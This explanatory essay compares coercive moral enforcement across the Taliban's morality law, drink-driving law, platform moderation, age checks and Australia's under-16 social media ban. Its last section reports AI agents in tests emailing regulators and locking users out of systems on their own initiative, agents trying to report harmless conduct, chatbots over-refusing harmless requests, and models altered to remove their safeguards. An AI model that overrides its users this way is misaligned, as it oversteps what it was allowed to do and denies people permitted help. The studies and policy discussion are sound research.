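### The Taliban's morality law

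Coercion does not always backfire, and the Taliban's continuing control over how Afghans dress is one example. A law published in August 2024 requires women to cover their faces and bodies outside the home. It also requires men to grow beards and attend communal prayers, and it bans playing music. The *Report on the Implementation, Enforcement and Impact of the Law* (2025), by the United Nations mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA), counts about 3,300 male inspectors in 28 of the 34 provinces. That is roughly one for every 13,000 Afghans, or about three times as many per head as the American Prohibition service had. Inspectors can destroy property and detain people for up to three days without involving a court. In the law's first six months, more than half the detentions that UNAMA documented concerned men's beards and hair, and some of those detained were barbers.

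Male relatives and drivers enforce the rules alongside the inspectors. Earlier instructions made male relatives liable for how women dressed, and the new law forbids drivers to carry a woman without a male guardian. Between August and October 2024, the share of women who saw male relatives as enforcing the rules rose from 22 to 44 per cent. UNAMA and its partners found the women through personal contacts, so the figures may not represent the country, but a family that may be punished for its members' conduct has good reason to police them.

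The Taliban punish people who fail to help enforce their rules, as Iran does with cafes and drivers. UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that in May 2026, inspectors in Logar province found a woman buying groceries without a guardian. They gave her a warning, but they slapped the shopkeeper, held him for several hours and made him promise in writing not to serve women without a guardian again. Acemoglu and Jackson, by contrast, assume that people report law-breakers because they want to.

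Coercion provoked open resistance in the western city of Herat. UNAMA's *Enforcement of the hijab requirement in Herat city* (2026) reports that inspectors arrested at least 30 women and girls between 6 and 8 June for not wearing a chador, a cloak that covers the body but leaves the face visible. On 9 June dozens of people protested in Jibreil, a mostly Shia area that earlier campaigns had also targeted. Security forces shot and killed a boy, injured at least four protesters and arrested at least 17. Afghan Witness' *Escalations in Herat and Underlying Reasons for Tensions in the Region* (2026) argues that the arrests became a tipping point because they added to sectarian fears and armed resistance in the region.

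Detentions in Herat then fell, "possibly because of increased compliance", according to UNAMA. But observers also noticed fewer women in the streets, reportedly because they were afraid of arrest. A woman who stays at home can't break a dress code for public places, so some of the apparent compliance may be withdrawal from public life. In October, *52 Women and One Girl Detained in Kabul and Herat, UNAMA Says* (Rahmati, 2026) reported a new round of detentions.

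Arrests by morality inspectors rose across Afghanistan during 2026. Atlas Press' *UN Report* (2026) gives UNAMA's count for January to March as 336. Reuters' *Afghan UN mission reports arbitrary detentions, ill-treatment by Taliban* (2026) gives the mission's counts as 389 for April to June and 443 for July to September. Cases of ill-treatment rose from 59 to 65 to 97 over the same quarters. The Taliban's spokesman rejected the latest findings and said the detentions were lawful.

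More arrests could mean more defiance, stricter inspectors or better monitoring. Inspectors also punish people in ways that arrest counts don't include. On one day in August they closed more than 100 shops in a market in Nangarhar province because the shopkeepers had missed communal prayers, according to the news site Afghan Paper (2026). They held two barbers in Paktika for a month, ten times the legal maximum.

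Even the Taliban have retreated from a rule. In November 2025, officials in Herat told clinics and shops to refuse women who were not wearing a burqa, which covers the face, unlike a chador. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, reported that admissions to the provincial hospital fell by 28 per cent in two days. The authorities denied giving such an order and went back to demanding chadors. The retreat fits the model, since the burqa rule was further from local practice than the chador rule, but the sudden damage to health care may have mattered more.

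The Taliban have had more success than Iran's rulers, and violence alone does not explain the difference, because Iran's rulers have also killed protesters. The Taliban had already shut girls out of secondary school and women out of universities and many jobs. With fewer women in public, each one who breaks the rule is easier to single out. Shutting women out also does great harm. In December 2024, 46 per cent of the aid organisations surveyed said their Afghan women staff could no longer go to the office. Coercion can produce compliance under these conditions, but the UN reports offer little evidence that people believe in the rule, and nobody knows how many would still comply if the inspectors left.

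### Drink-driving and the successes that people forget

Coercion has also worked in democracies. Britain's Road Safety Act 1967 set a blood-alcohol limit for drivers and let the police demand breath tests. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights, when drink-driving was most common, fell by about two-thirds at first. Much of the gain faded as drivers learned how unlikely they were to be tested.

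Official estimates put drink-drive deaths in Great Britain at about 1,640 in 1979 and 230 in 2019. Roads and cars also became safer over those forty years, and other road deaths fell by about two-thirds. If drink-drive deaths had fallen only by the same proportion, there would have been about 530 in 2019. Something specific to drink-driving must account for the difference of about 300, probably a mixture of enforcement, publicity and growing disapproval.

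Drink-driving resembles a morals offence in that there is usually no complainant. Most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone, so the police have to go looking for them. But the drink-driving law has advantages that Prohibition lacked. It leaves people free to drink if they take a taxi or stay at home, and it sets a blood-alcohol limit above zero. A breath test gives a number, which leaves less to an officer's judgement. Since every road user is a possible victim, a driver who never drinks has a strong reason to support the law.

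Few people would list drink-driving law as an attempt to enforce morality, and leaving out successes like this makes such attempts look less effective than they were. Suppose governments make 100 rules against conduct they consider wrong, and half succeed. If people come to think of 40 of the 50 successful rules as ordinary safety or criminal law, 60 rules remain on the list, and only 10 of them worked. The success rate then appears to be 17 per cent, when it was 50 per cent.

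Forgetting rules that failed quietly, such as the old American laws against fornication, creates a bias in the other direction. We don't know which bias is larger, so a list of famous failures can't show how often moral enforcement fails. Laws against duelling, which Jackson discussed with Stanford News (2014), could be counted as a failure or a success. They were ineffective as long as gentlemen thought honour required them to fight. Today a man who killed someone in a duel would face a murder charge, and hardly anyone would call that enforcing morality.

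## Automated moderation and age checks on online platforms

Online platforms such as Facebook and TikTok enforce rules about speech and decency on a far larger scale than any church court or police force did. In September 2023 the European Union opened a public database of platforms' moderation decisions. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues found that the eight largest social media platforms reported 353 million decisions in the database's first hundred days. Geneva's Consistory issued 9,256 suspensions from communion in 67 years, and the platforms made that many decisions about every four minutes.

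Moderation means removing, hiding or otherwise restricting what users post. Some of it protects people who have a clear complaint, such as the target of a threat. Rules against nudity are closer to old laws on morals offences, because the person who posts a picture and the people who view it may all have no objection.

### From a written rule to a removed post

A platform starts with a written policy, such as a rule that users may not threaten anyone with violence. Staff label thousands of posts by whether they break the rule, and engineers use these examples to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a new post is to break it. A large language model can do the same job with fewer examples, because engineers can give it the policy in words.

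The result is usually a score between 0 and 1. The company picks a threshold, and the system removes posts that score above it. Posts that score a little lower may go to a human reviewer or appear in fewer people's feeds. The user receives a notice and can usually appeal.

Suppose that users publish a million posts a day and 10,000 of them break a rule. An invented classifier might perform like this:

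| Threshold | Violations removed | Violations missed | Innocent posts removed | Mistakes as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 198 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 990 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 8,500 | 1,500 | 9,900 | 54% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 catches 2,500 more violations but removes 8,910 more innocent posts. Innocent posts are so much more common than violations that more than half of all removals are then mistakes, even though the system still leaves up 99 per cent of innocent posts.

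The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a post with a score of s really does have a probability s of breaking the rule, then removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up when

s × M > (1 − s) × W

where M is the harm from missing a violation and W is the harm from a wrongful removal. If missing a video of child abuse is 99 times as bad as wrongly removing a family video, the platform should remove anything that scores above 0.01. If missing an insult is only as bad as wrongly removing a joke, it should remove only posts that score above 0.5.

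In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers away from work, YouTube let software remove more videos without review and accepted that more of the removed videos would have broken no rules. Its reports show about 6 million removals in the first quarter and 11.4 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and the share that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. But fewer than 3 per cent of the second quarter's removals led to an appeal, so the reports can't show how many of the other removed videos had broken no rules.

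### What platforms disclose

The European database exists because of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a post. Every published statement includes whether the decision was automated, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, notes that the database records automated detection separately. This is useful because software may find a post that a person then judges.

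Platforms have not filled in these fields reliably. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that X, formerly Twitter, reported no automated actions to the database even though its transparency reports mentioned some automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded none in the database. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the database how many decisions software makes alone.

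The reasons platforms give are often uninformative. The law requires them to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark, and *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that most submissions cite only a violation of the platform's terms. By contrast, when London constables took a silver spoon from the distiller Francis Askey in 1691, he knew that his offence was working on a Sunday.

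### Meta's change of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would moderate less. It ended professional fact-checking in the United States. Its software would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but for lesser ones the company would go back to relying on complainants and informers, generally acting only after a user reported a post.

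Meta also began allowing users to refer to women as "household objects or property", according to CNN's *Calling women 'household objects' now permitted on Facebook* (2025), and in some circumstances to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

Meta's main argument was that it made too many moderation mistakes. Its head of global affairs wrote that it had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking* (Ortutay, 2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also named "recent elections" as a catalyst.

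EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, some of which had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content heavily. But it objected that Meta was relaxing its rules selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97 per cent of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. This forecast was based on the announced policies, whose effects nobody had yet measured.

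Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent, and bullying and harassment rose slightly. These figures fit the trade-off in the table above, in which fewer wrongful removals come with more missed violations.

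Meta's figures cover only content that Meta still forbids. When the company permits an insult that it used to remove, posts containing the insult drop out of the figures even if they become more common. The figures therefore cannot show whether women or gay and transgender users now see more abuse.

### Banned communities that moved

Online bans seem to cause less displacement than might be expected, given that a banned group can open a new site within hours. In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, closed one forum devoted to mocking fat people and another devoted to racism against black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that more members than expected stopped using Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. The forums they moved to within Reddit did not become noticeably more hateful.

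That research could not follow people who left the site. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did so for two other banned forums, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual partners. In 2021 they reported that each group had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after moving to a website it had set up. But the Trump supporters' language showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

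A smaller, angrier group may still do less harm in total. Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts a day, of which 5 per cent are hostile. If it moves and shrinks to 3,000 posts a day, of which 10 per cent are hostile, hostile posts fall from 500 to 300. That is an improvement if the main danger is that many people will read them, but it may not be if the main danger is a few members turning violent after spending their days among people who agree with them.

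Departures can also make enforcement look more effective than it is. Geneva became more obedient partly because its committed Catholics left, and a platform's figures improve in the same way when it expels its worst users. But the 80 per cent fall on Reddit was among people who stayed, so the ban seems to have changed how some of them wrote, at least on that site.

### Coded words

Users can also stay on a platform and change their vocabulary to avoid moderation. On TikTok, many write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". Stevie Chancellor and colleagues studied an earlier example on Instagram. After the platform restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users adopted misspellings such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap", which became more elaborate over time. The communities that used these variants participated more and showed more support for eating disorders, and the associated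 posts expressed more self-harm.

The people most committed to the forbidden subject were probably also the most willing to learn the new spellings. The restriction may therefore have concentrated them without making anyone more ill, which could explain the apparent backlash.

Coded words also don't reliably show what a platform removes. Many users avoid a word because they have heard, correctly or not, that the platform penalizes it. If engineers teach a classifier that "unalive" refers to death, it may flag people who use the word to talk about grief or ask for help.

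### Unequal mistakes

London's reforming constables learned to leave lords alone because lords could retaliate. A classifier can't be intimidated, but it can still treat groups unequally if the people who labelled its training examples did. Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers drew labellers' attention to the dialect, they marked fewer of these tweets as offensive, so better instructions can reduce the bias.

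Enforcement also varies by language. After the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. At the time Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so Arabic speakers faced more automatic enforcement while hostile posts in Hebrew were more likely to stay up.

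The same words can also mean different things depending on who says them and to whom. Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues ran drag queens' tweets through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. Perspective rated some drag queens as more toxic than prominent white nationalists, partly because it treated friendly mock insults as real ones.

Current language models handle context better than the programs in these studies, so the gaps may have narrowed. But none of the errors required a prejudiced or corrupt enforcer, and replacing officers with software would not by itself prevent them.

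### Leaving a platform

The comparison with churches and states fails in one important respect because users can leave a platform. Much of what platforms remove is lawful and breaks only the company's own terms. A company cannot flog or jail anyone, and its heaviest penalty is usually the loss of an account. A banned user is in much the same position as an excluded Calvinist in France, who had another church to go to.

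People who leave a platform can lose contact with friends or customers who stay. Leaving also doesn't free them from a rule that a government imposes on every platform, which is what laws on age checks try to do.

### Age checks in American states

Like Prohibition, age-check laws for pornography punish the supplier and not the customer. They are easier to defend than Prohibition under Mill's harm principle, which protects only adults from paternalism. But to keep children out, a site also has to ask every adult for proof of age.

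Louisiana's age-verification law took effect in January 2023, and by January 2026, 25 states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The laws are likely to last, according to the paper, because the Supreme Court has ruled in their favour. Most require a government identity document or something equivalent. Pornhub, the largest pornography site, blocked everyone in most of these states instead of checking ages. Its biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

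Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) registered the methods and predictions for *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. They used Google search data and compared each state that had an age-check law with a weighted average of states without one, as researchers had done for Rhode Island. After three months, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower and searches for its largest non-compliant rival were 48.1 per cent higher. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a device appear to be somewhere else, rose by 23.6 per cent.

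These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how much pornography people gave up. Google also determines location by internet address. If a man in Texas uses a VPN to appear to be in Canada, his search for Pornhub isn't counted in the Texas figures, which makes the law look more effective.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided this problem in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose home locations they knew. Of every 100 hours that panel members had spent on the top 25 pornography sites, about 50 had been on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to sites that ignored the law, and 10 stopped. Someone who looked only at Pornhub would have seen time on the site fall by 54 per cent and might have judged the law very successful.

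The panel included only adults, and the records did not include private browsing. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about children and found that it was mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back on pornography less than those aged 25 to 44, mainly because they used VPNs more, so teenagers might also have cut back little. But pornography use on desktop computers fell further in homes with children than in homes without, which could mean that some children had stopped.

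The law drove customers towards suppliers willing to break it, as happens with black markets. One proposal is to have the phone or computer confirm its owner's age to each site, so that a VPN would no longer get around the check. Brown and colleagues point out that people could still visit sites that ignore this confirmation.

### Britain after July 2025

Britain's rules apply nationwide, and a regulator, Ofcom, enforces them. Since 25 July 2025, sites that show pornography have had to use what the law calls highly effective age checks. On the pornography sites that Ofcom analysed, 68 per cent of completed checks used software that estimates age from a picture of the user's face.

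Such software needs a threshold too. If a site admits everyone who looks 18, many 17-year-olds will get in. Ofcom therefore recommends a higher "challenge age", such as 25. Users who look younger than that have to prove their age in another way. A higher challenge age stops more children but inconveniences more adults.

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counts more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks and another ten blocked British users. Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73 per cent of those sites had introduced checks or blocked British users.

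Visits to pornography sites fell by a third in the first three months of the rules, according to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). But Jain's *UK Age Verification Witnesses Boost in VPN Usage*, citing Ofcom's data, reports that daily VPN users rose from roughly 650,000 before the rules to 1.5 million in mid-August, then settled at around 900,000 in November. Some of the missing visits must have come from people who used VPNs and so appeared to be abroad. Most of them were probably adults, since only 5 per cent of children told Ofcom that they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, though children may have under-reported this.

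Ofcom also installed software on the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14, which gives better evidence than asking them what they visit. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 8 per cent visited a pornography site in a four-week period, but half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, often too short for the child to have gained access. Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier round of the study, before the rules took effect, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8 between the two rounds.

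Five children are too few to prove much, and one case shows the limits of the checks. A 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the earlier round visited 25 pornography sites in the later one. Nearly half of the sites the panel visited had no age check, and children often found sites through search engines. Still, an age check gives some protection to a child who gives up after ten seconds, and a younger child who is only curious may be more likely to give up than a determined teenager.

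There is little sign so far that the rules are shielding children from harmful posts on social media. The share of 11- to 17-year-olds who recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks was 70 per cent before the rules and 73 per cent afterwards. Some of the largest platforms infer users' ages from their behaviour on the service, and Ofcom doubts that this works well enough.

Officials are now looking at VPNs, which people can use to avoid age checks. When *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult sites in Europe, only one appeared to detect VPNs, and two others checked every visitor's age regardless of apparent location. PC Pro quotes England's children's commissioner, who called VPNs "absolutely a loophole that needs closing". But companies also use VPNs to give employees access to their networks. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments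 may be tempted to ban VPNs and other privacy tools, or even restrict which operating systems people can install, to make age checks work. Congress likewise responded to evasion of Prohibition by toughening the law.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A company that fails to do so can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, but there are no penalties for children or their parents.

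The regulator initially counted about 4.7 million accounts that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted, according to Social Media Today. One child may have several accounts and can open new ones, so the count measures children's behaviour no better than arrests measure crime.

Surveys show a smaller effect. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, since children can watch many videos without an account or borrow somebody else's. Use of Pinterest, which the ban does not cover, rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent.

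The survey had no comparison group. Children tend to join social media as they get older, so account ownership might have risen over those months without the ban, and the true effect may be somewhat larger than the measured fall. A study of 408 adolescents in the *British Medical Journal* offers a rough comparison. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

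Children kept their accounts after Australia's social media ban mainly because the companies enforced it weakly. Half of the children who still had accounts told the regulator that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. The government has compared the ban to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), but a shop assistant, unlike a platform, can see the child trying to buy beer.

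Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bans Fail*, argue that other teenagers matter as much as the software. In their survey, 63.8 per cent of 14- and 15-year-olds had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of Australians aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have behaved like the older one, the rate of compliance is

1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1 = 27 per cent

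On average, the banned teenagers said that 68 per cent of their peers would have to stop before they would stop themselves. This resembles Acemoglu and Jackson's model, in which people obey when enough others do. If 27 per cent comply, but fewer than that are willing to comply when only 27 per cent do, some will go back to the platforms. The remaining compliers then have less reason to stay off. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that compliance would settle at around 15 per cent. Teenagers also saw those who complied as less popular, so the people most likely to be imitated were still online.

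That forecast relies on what teenagers say they would do. Bursztyn and Duckworth also hold shares in a company that makes digital wellness tools and could benefit if people came to doubt bans. The regulator's survey, which covered the same children before and after the ban, also counts against the forecast. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed.

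About two-thirds of the children said the ban had not affected them. Some of the others described better relationships, a greater sense of safety and less pressure to be online, while some found it harder to keep in touch with friends. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3 per cent before the ban to 33.3 per cent three months into it.

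## Chatbots and AI agents that refuse, reproach or report their users

Platforms mostly police what people publish. Chatbot companies also decide what their software will help adults do in private, and their staff sometimes tell the police what a user typed. If a chatbot refuses a request, the user can look for help elsewhere, but a report may lead to a police visit.

### Harmless requests that chatbots refuse

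Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, and many add a separate filter that blocks conversations. Like moderation software, both make mistakes, partly because harmless requests often use the same words as harmful ones. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 per cent of them and partly refused another 22 per cent.

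Röttger's team designed the questions to provoke wrongful refusals, so such refusals are much rarer in everyday use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests in the company's tests. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service that received a billion harmless requests a day would still refuse a million of them.

Developers face the same trade-off as platforms. Justin Cui and colleagues tested more than two dozen models in 2024 and found that models that rejected more of the dangerous requests usually rejected more of the harmless ones too. The correlation between the models' rankings on these two measures was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

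Some newer safeguards still make crude mistakes. Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, gave AI agents simple office tasks and planted messages addressed to other AI systems in the material the agents had to read. Half the messages were in plain English and half in a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's filter stopped 45 of 64 sessions with a harmful message in cipher and 42 of 64 with a harmless one. It stopped none of the plain-English sessions, even those with a harmful message, so it seems to have reacted to the cipher rather than to what the message asked for.

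### How users react to refusals and reproach

Users dislike moral refusals more than other kinds. In 2025 Stefan Pasch analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and pick the better one. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals citing a technical limitation. Users minded ethical refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive or the refusal included a detailed explanation.

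Two experiments suggest how chatbots can refuse requests in ways that annoy people less. In 2024, Joel Wester and colleagues found that short refusals without a reason frustrated people most, and that people generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. In 2025, Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge different responses to risky questions. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's motives for asking made almost no difference to their reactions.

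All three studies measured what people thought of an answer, not whether they then gave up their plans. A man who wants to send his former wife threatening emails may resent a chatbot's lecture and still decide not to send them, or he may ask another chatbot for help.

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions that could enable violence, but to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons while leaving out operational details. In October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking and even if other websites have the information. It will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on seriously harming another person.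 Ending the chat stops ChatGPT from helping with an attack, but it also cuts off a conversation that might have calmed the person down.

Some refusals protect users from themselves. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses a household robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. It argues that machines should give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, but not one that protects others. This distinction is close to Mill's harm principle.

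They would also let users overrule refusals based on law or ethics, provided the users understand which rule they are breaking and accept liability. That is reasonable for a passenger who orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital. It is much less convincing for a request to send phishing emails, another of their examples, because a fraudster who expects never to be caught loses nothing by accepting liability.

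### Models without safeguards

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Other people then alter these models to stop them refusing requests, and share the modified versions. In 2025 Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 collections of modified models and tested 20 models. On average, the modified models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified models. The top 5 per cent of suppliers accounted for more than 60 per cent of downloads.

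These suppliers resemble a black market because they serve people whom the main companies turn away. But the models are usually free and legal to download, so there is no crime tariff, and suppliers have no large profits to fight over or spend on bribes. Downloads are also a poor measure of misuse, because a novelist trying to write a convincing murderer may download the same model as a man planning a murder.

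The value of a refusal therefore depends on the task. If a free model can write a threatening letter just as well, a chatbot's refusal prevents very little. If only the most capable models can help with a task, refusal can prevent it until free models catch up.

### Agents that report on their own initiative

An AI agent with an email account can report its users as well as refuse their requests. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that in tests Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities about its users' apparent crimes. In one test, it was working for an invented drug company when it found evidence of a plan to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, and it emailed American regulators. In other tests it locked users out of computer systems. The testers had given it powerful tools and told it to take initiative.

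Anthropic later investigated the causes with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to test another in staged situations. The testers placed agents in fictional organisations, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. They then changed one feature at a time. Reporting fell most when they removed the instruction to act independently, and it also fell when the organisation's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. An AI judge scored each model's reporting from 0 to 1, giving Claude Opus 4.1 about 0.8 in the original situation and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 0.25.

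Some agents tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to reduce harm. Story elements such as a secret memo and an executive who seems guilty may be enough to produce a report, even when the conduct is harmless.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents from several developers on a wider range of staged misconduct. The researchers defined whistleblowing as any attempt to send information outside the conversation without the user's approval. This included emails to the company's own compliance office as well as to the government or the press, though an employer would see these very differently.

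They found that the rate of reporting varied widely between families of models. It rose substantially when instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or when the agent had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. The researchers also looked for signs that the models recognised they were being tested, and found fewer than in comparable earlier work. Because all the misconduct was invented, these experiments can't show how often agents report people in real offices.

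Guey and colleagues found that agents seldom told their own users about suspicious messages unless instructed to. Telling the user is not agentic reporting, but the finding also suggests that whoever writes an agent's instructions has a great deal of control over whether it informs on anybody.

### What developers' rules say about acting unasked

Both companies now tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. In a document it calls Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation", a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may refuse to help without giving reasons, but it should not pretend to be helping. Anthropic accepts that whistleblowing could in principle be right in severe cases once other options have run out. For now, it asks Claude to rule this out,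 because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which the company's fixed rules override developers' instructions, which in turn override users' instructions. If two fixed rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. The document also bars models from pursuing aims such as whistleblowing and vigilantism on their own account. OpenAI says elsewhere that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

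These rules allow cautious reporting. A company can authorise an agent to send concerns to its compliance office, and the agent can tell its user why it will not continue. Neither measure helps much if the company's leaders are committing the crime.

The rules also apply only to the models. Anthropic's staff can still report a user, so a user who learns that Claude should not report him might wrongly assume that his conversations are private.

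### AI agents and paid informers

Unlike some of London's informers, an AI agent has no use for bribes. It also has no offences of its own to hide, so it could report every law-breaker even where they keep quiet about one another, as in Acemoglu and Jackson's model.

A person with a grudge could use an honest AI agent to make a false accusation. Suppose a dismissed accountant leaves forged invoices in a shared folder. An agent finds them and reports fraud to the tax office, which may take the report seriously because a machine has nothing to gain by lying. A court can punish a human informer for perjury, but it can't punish the agent, and the accountant's name isn't on the report. A fault in a model can also produce the same false accusation in every office that uses the model.

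*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system to deal with some of these problems. Agents would report only wrongdoing by the organisation that made or deployed them, and only through approved channels. A report would normally go first to internal compliance, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator, though an urgent one could skip internal compliance. Someone would check each claim against the evidence before acting on it.

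They would treat reports about users separately, as exceptions to a duty of confidentiality like a doctor's. They discuss, for example, a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and calls the police, and they think people should have very strong privacy protection at home. That seems right for a morals offence like this, since the report would do more to destroy the family's trust in its house than to prevent harm. The case is harder if the house overhears someone planning a murder.

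### When a company's staff call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, according to The Next Web (2026). Some saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so, and the company only banned the account. In February 2026 the same user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

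Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) maintained that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June. But OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, and a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. The company also found that its detection system had missed a second account, which the killer opened after the ban. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) claims that the killer relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting.

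The critics have a strong case, because employees saw the danger eight months before the shooting and OpenAI now says it would act differently. But nobody can know whether a report to the police in June would have prevented it. The police might have found no grounds to act, or might have visited her once and closed the case.

OpenAI's software now passes flagged conversations to trained staff, who review the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the account or send it for a deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. People decide whether to report, so this is not agentic reporting.

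OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made more than 200 such referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

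OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, so OpenAI seems to volunteer far more urgent information than the authorities ask for. In the same six months, OpenAI made 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to an American clearing house. That is about 300 times as many per quarter as its police referrals. Software can match many illegal images against known ones, but a person has to judge whether a threat is serious.

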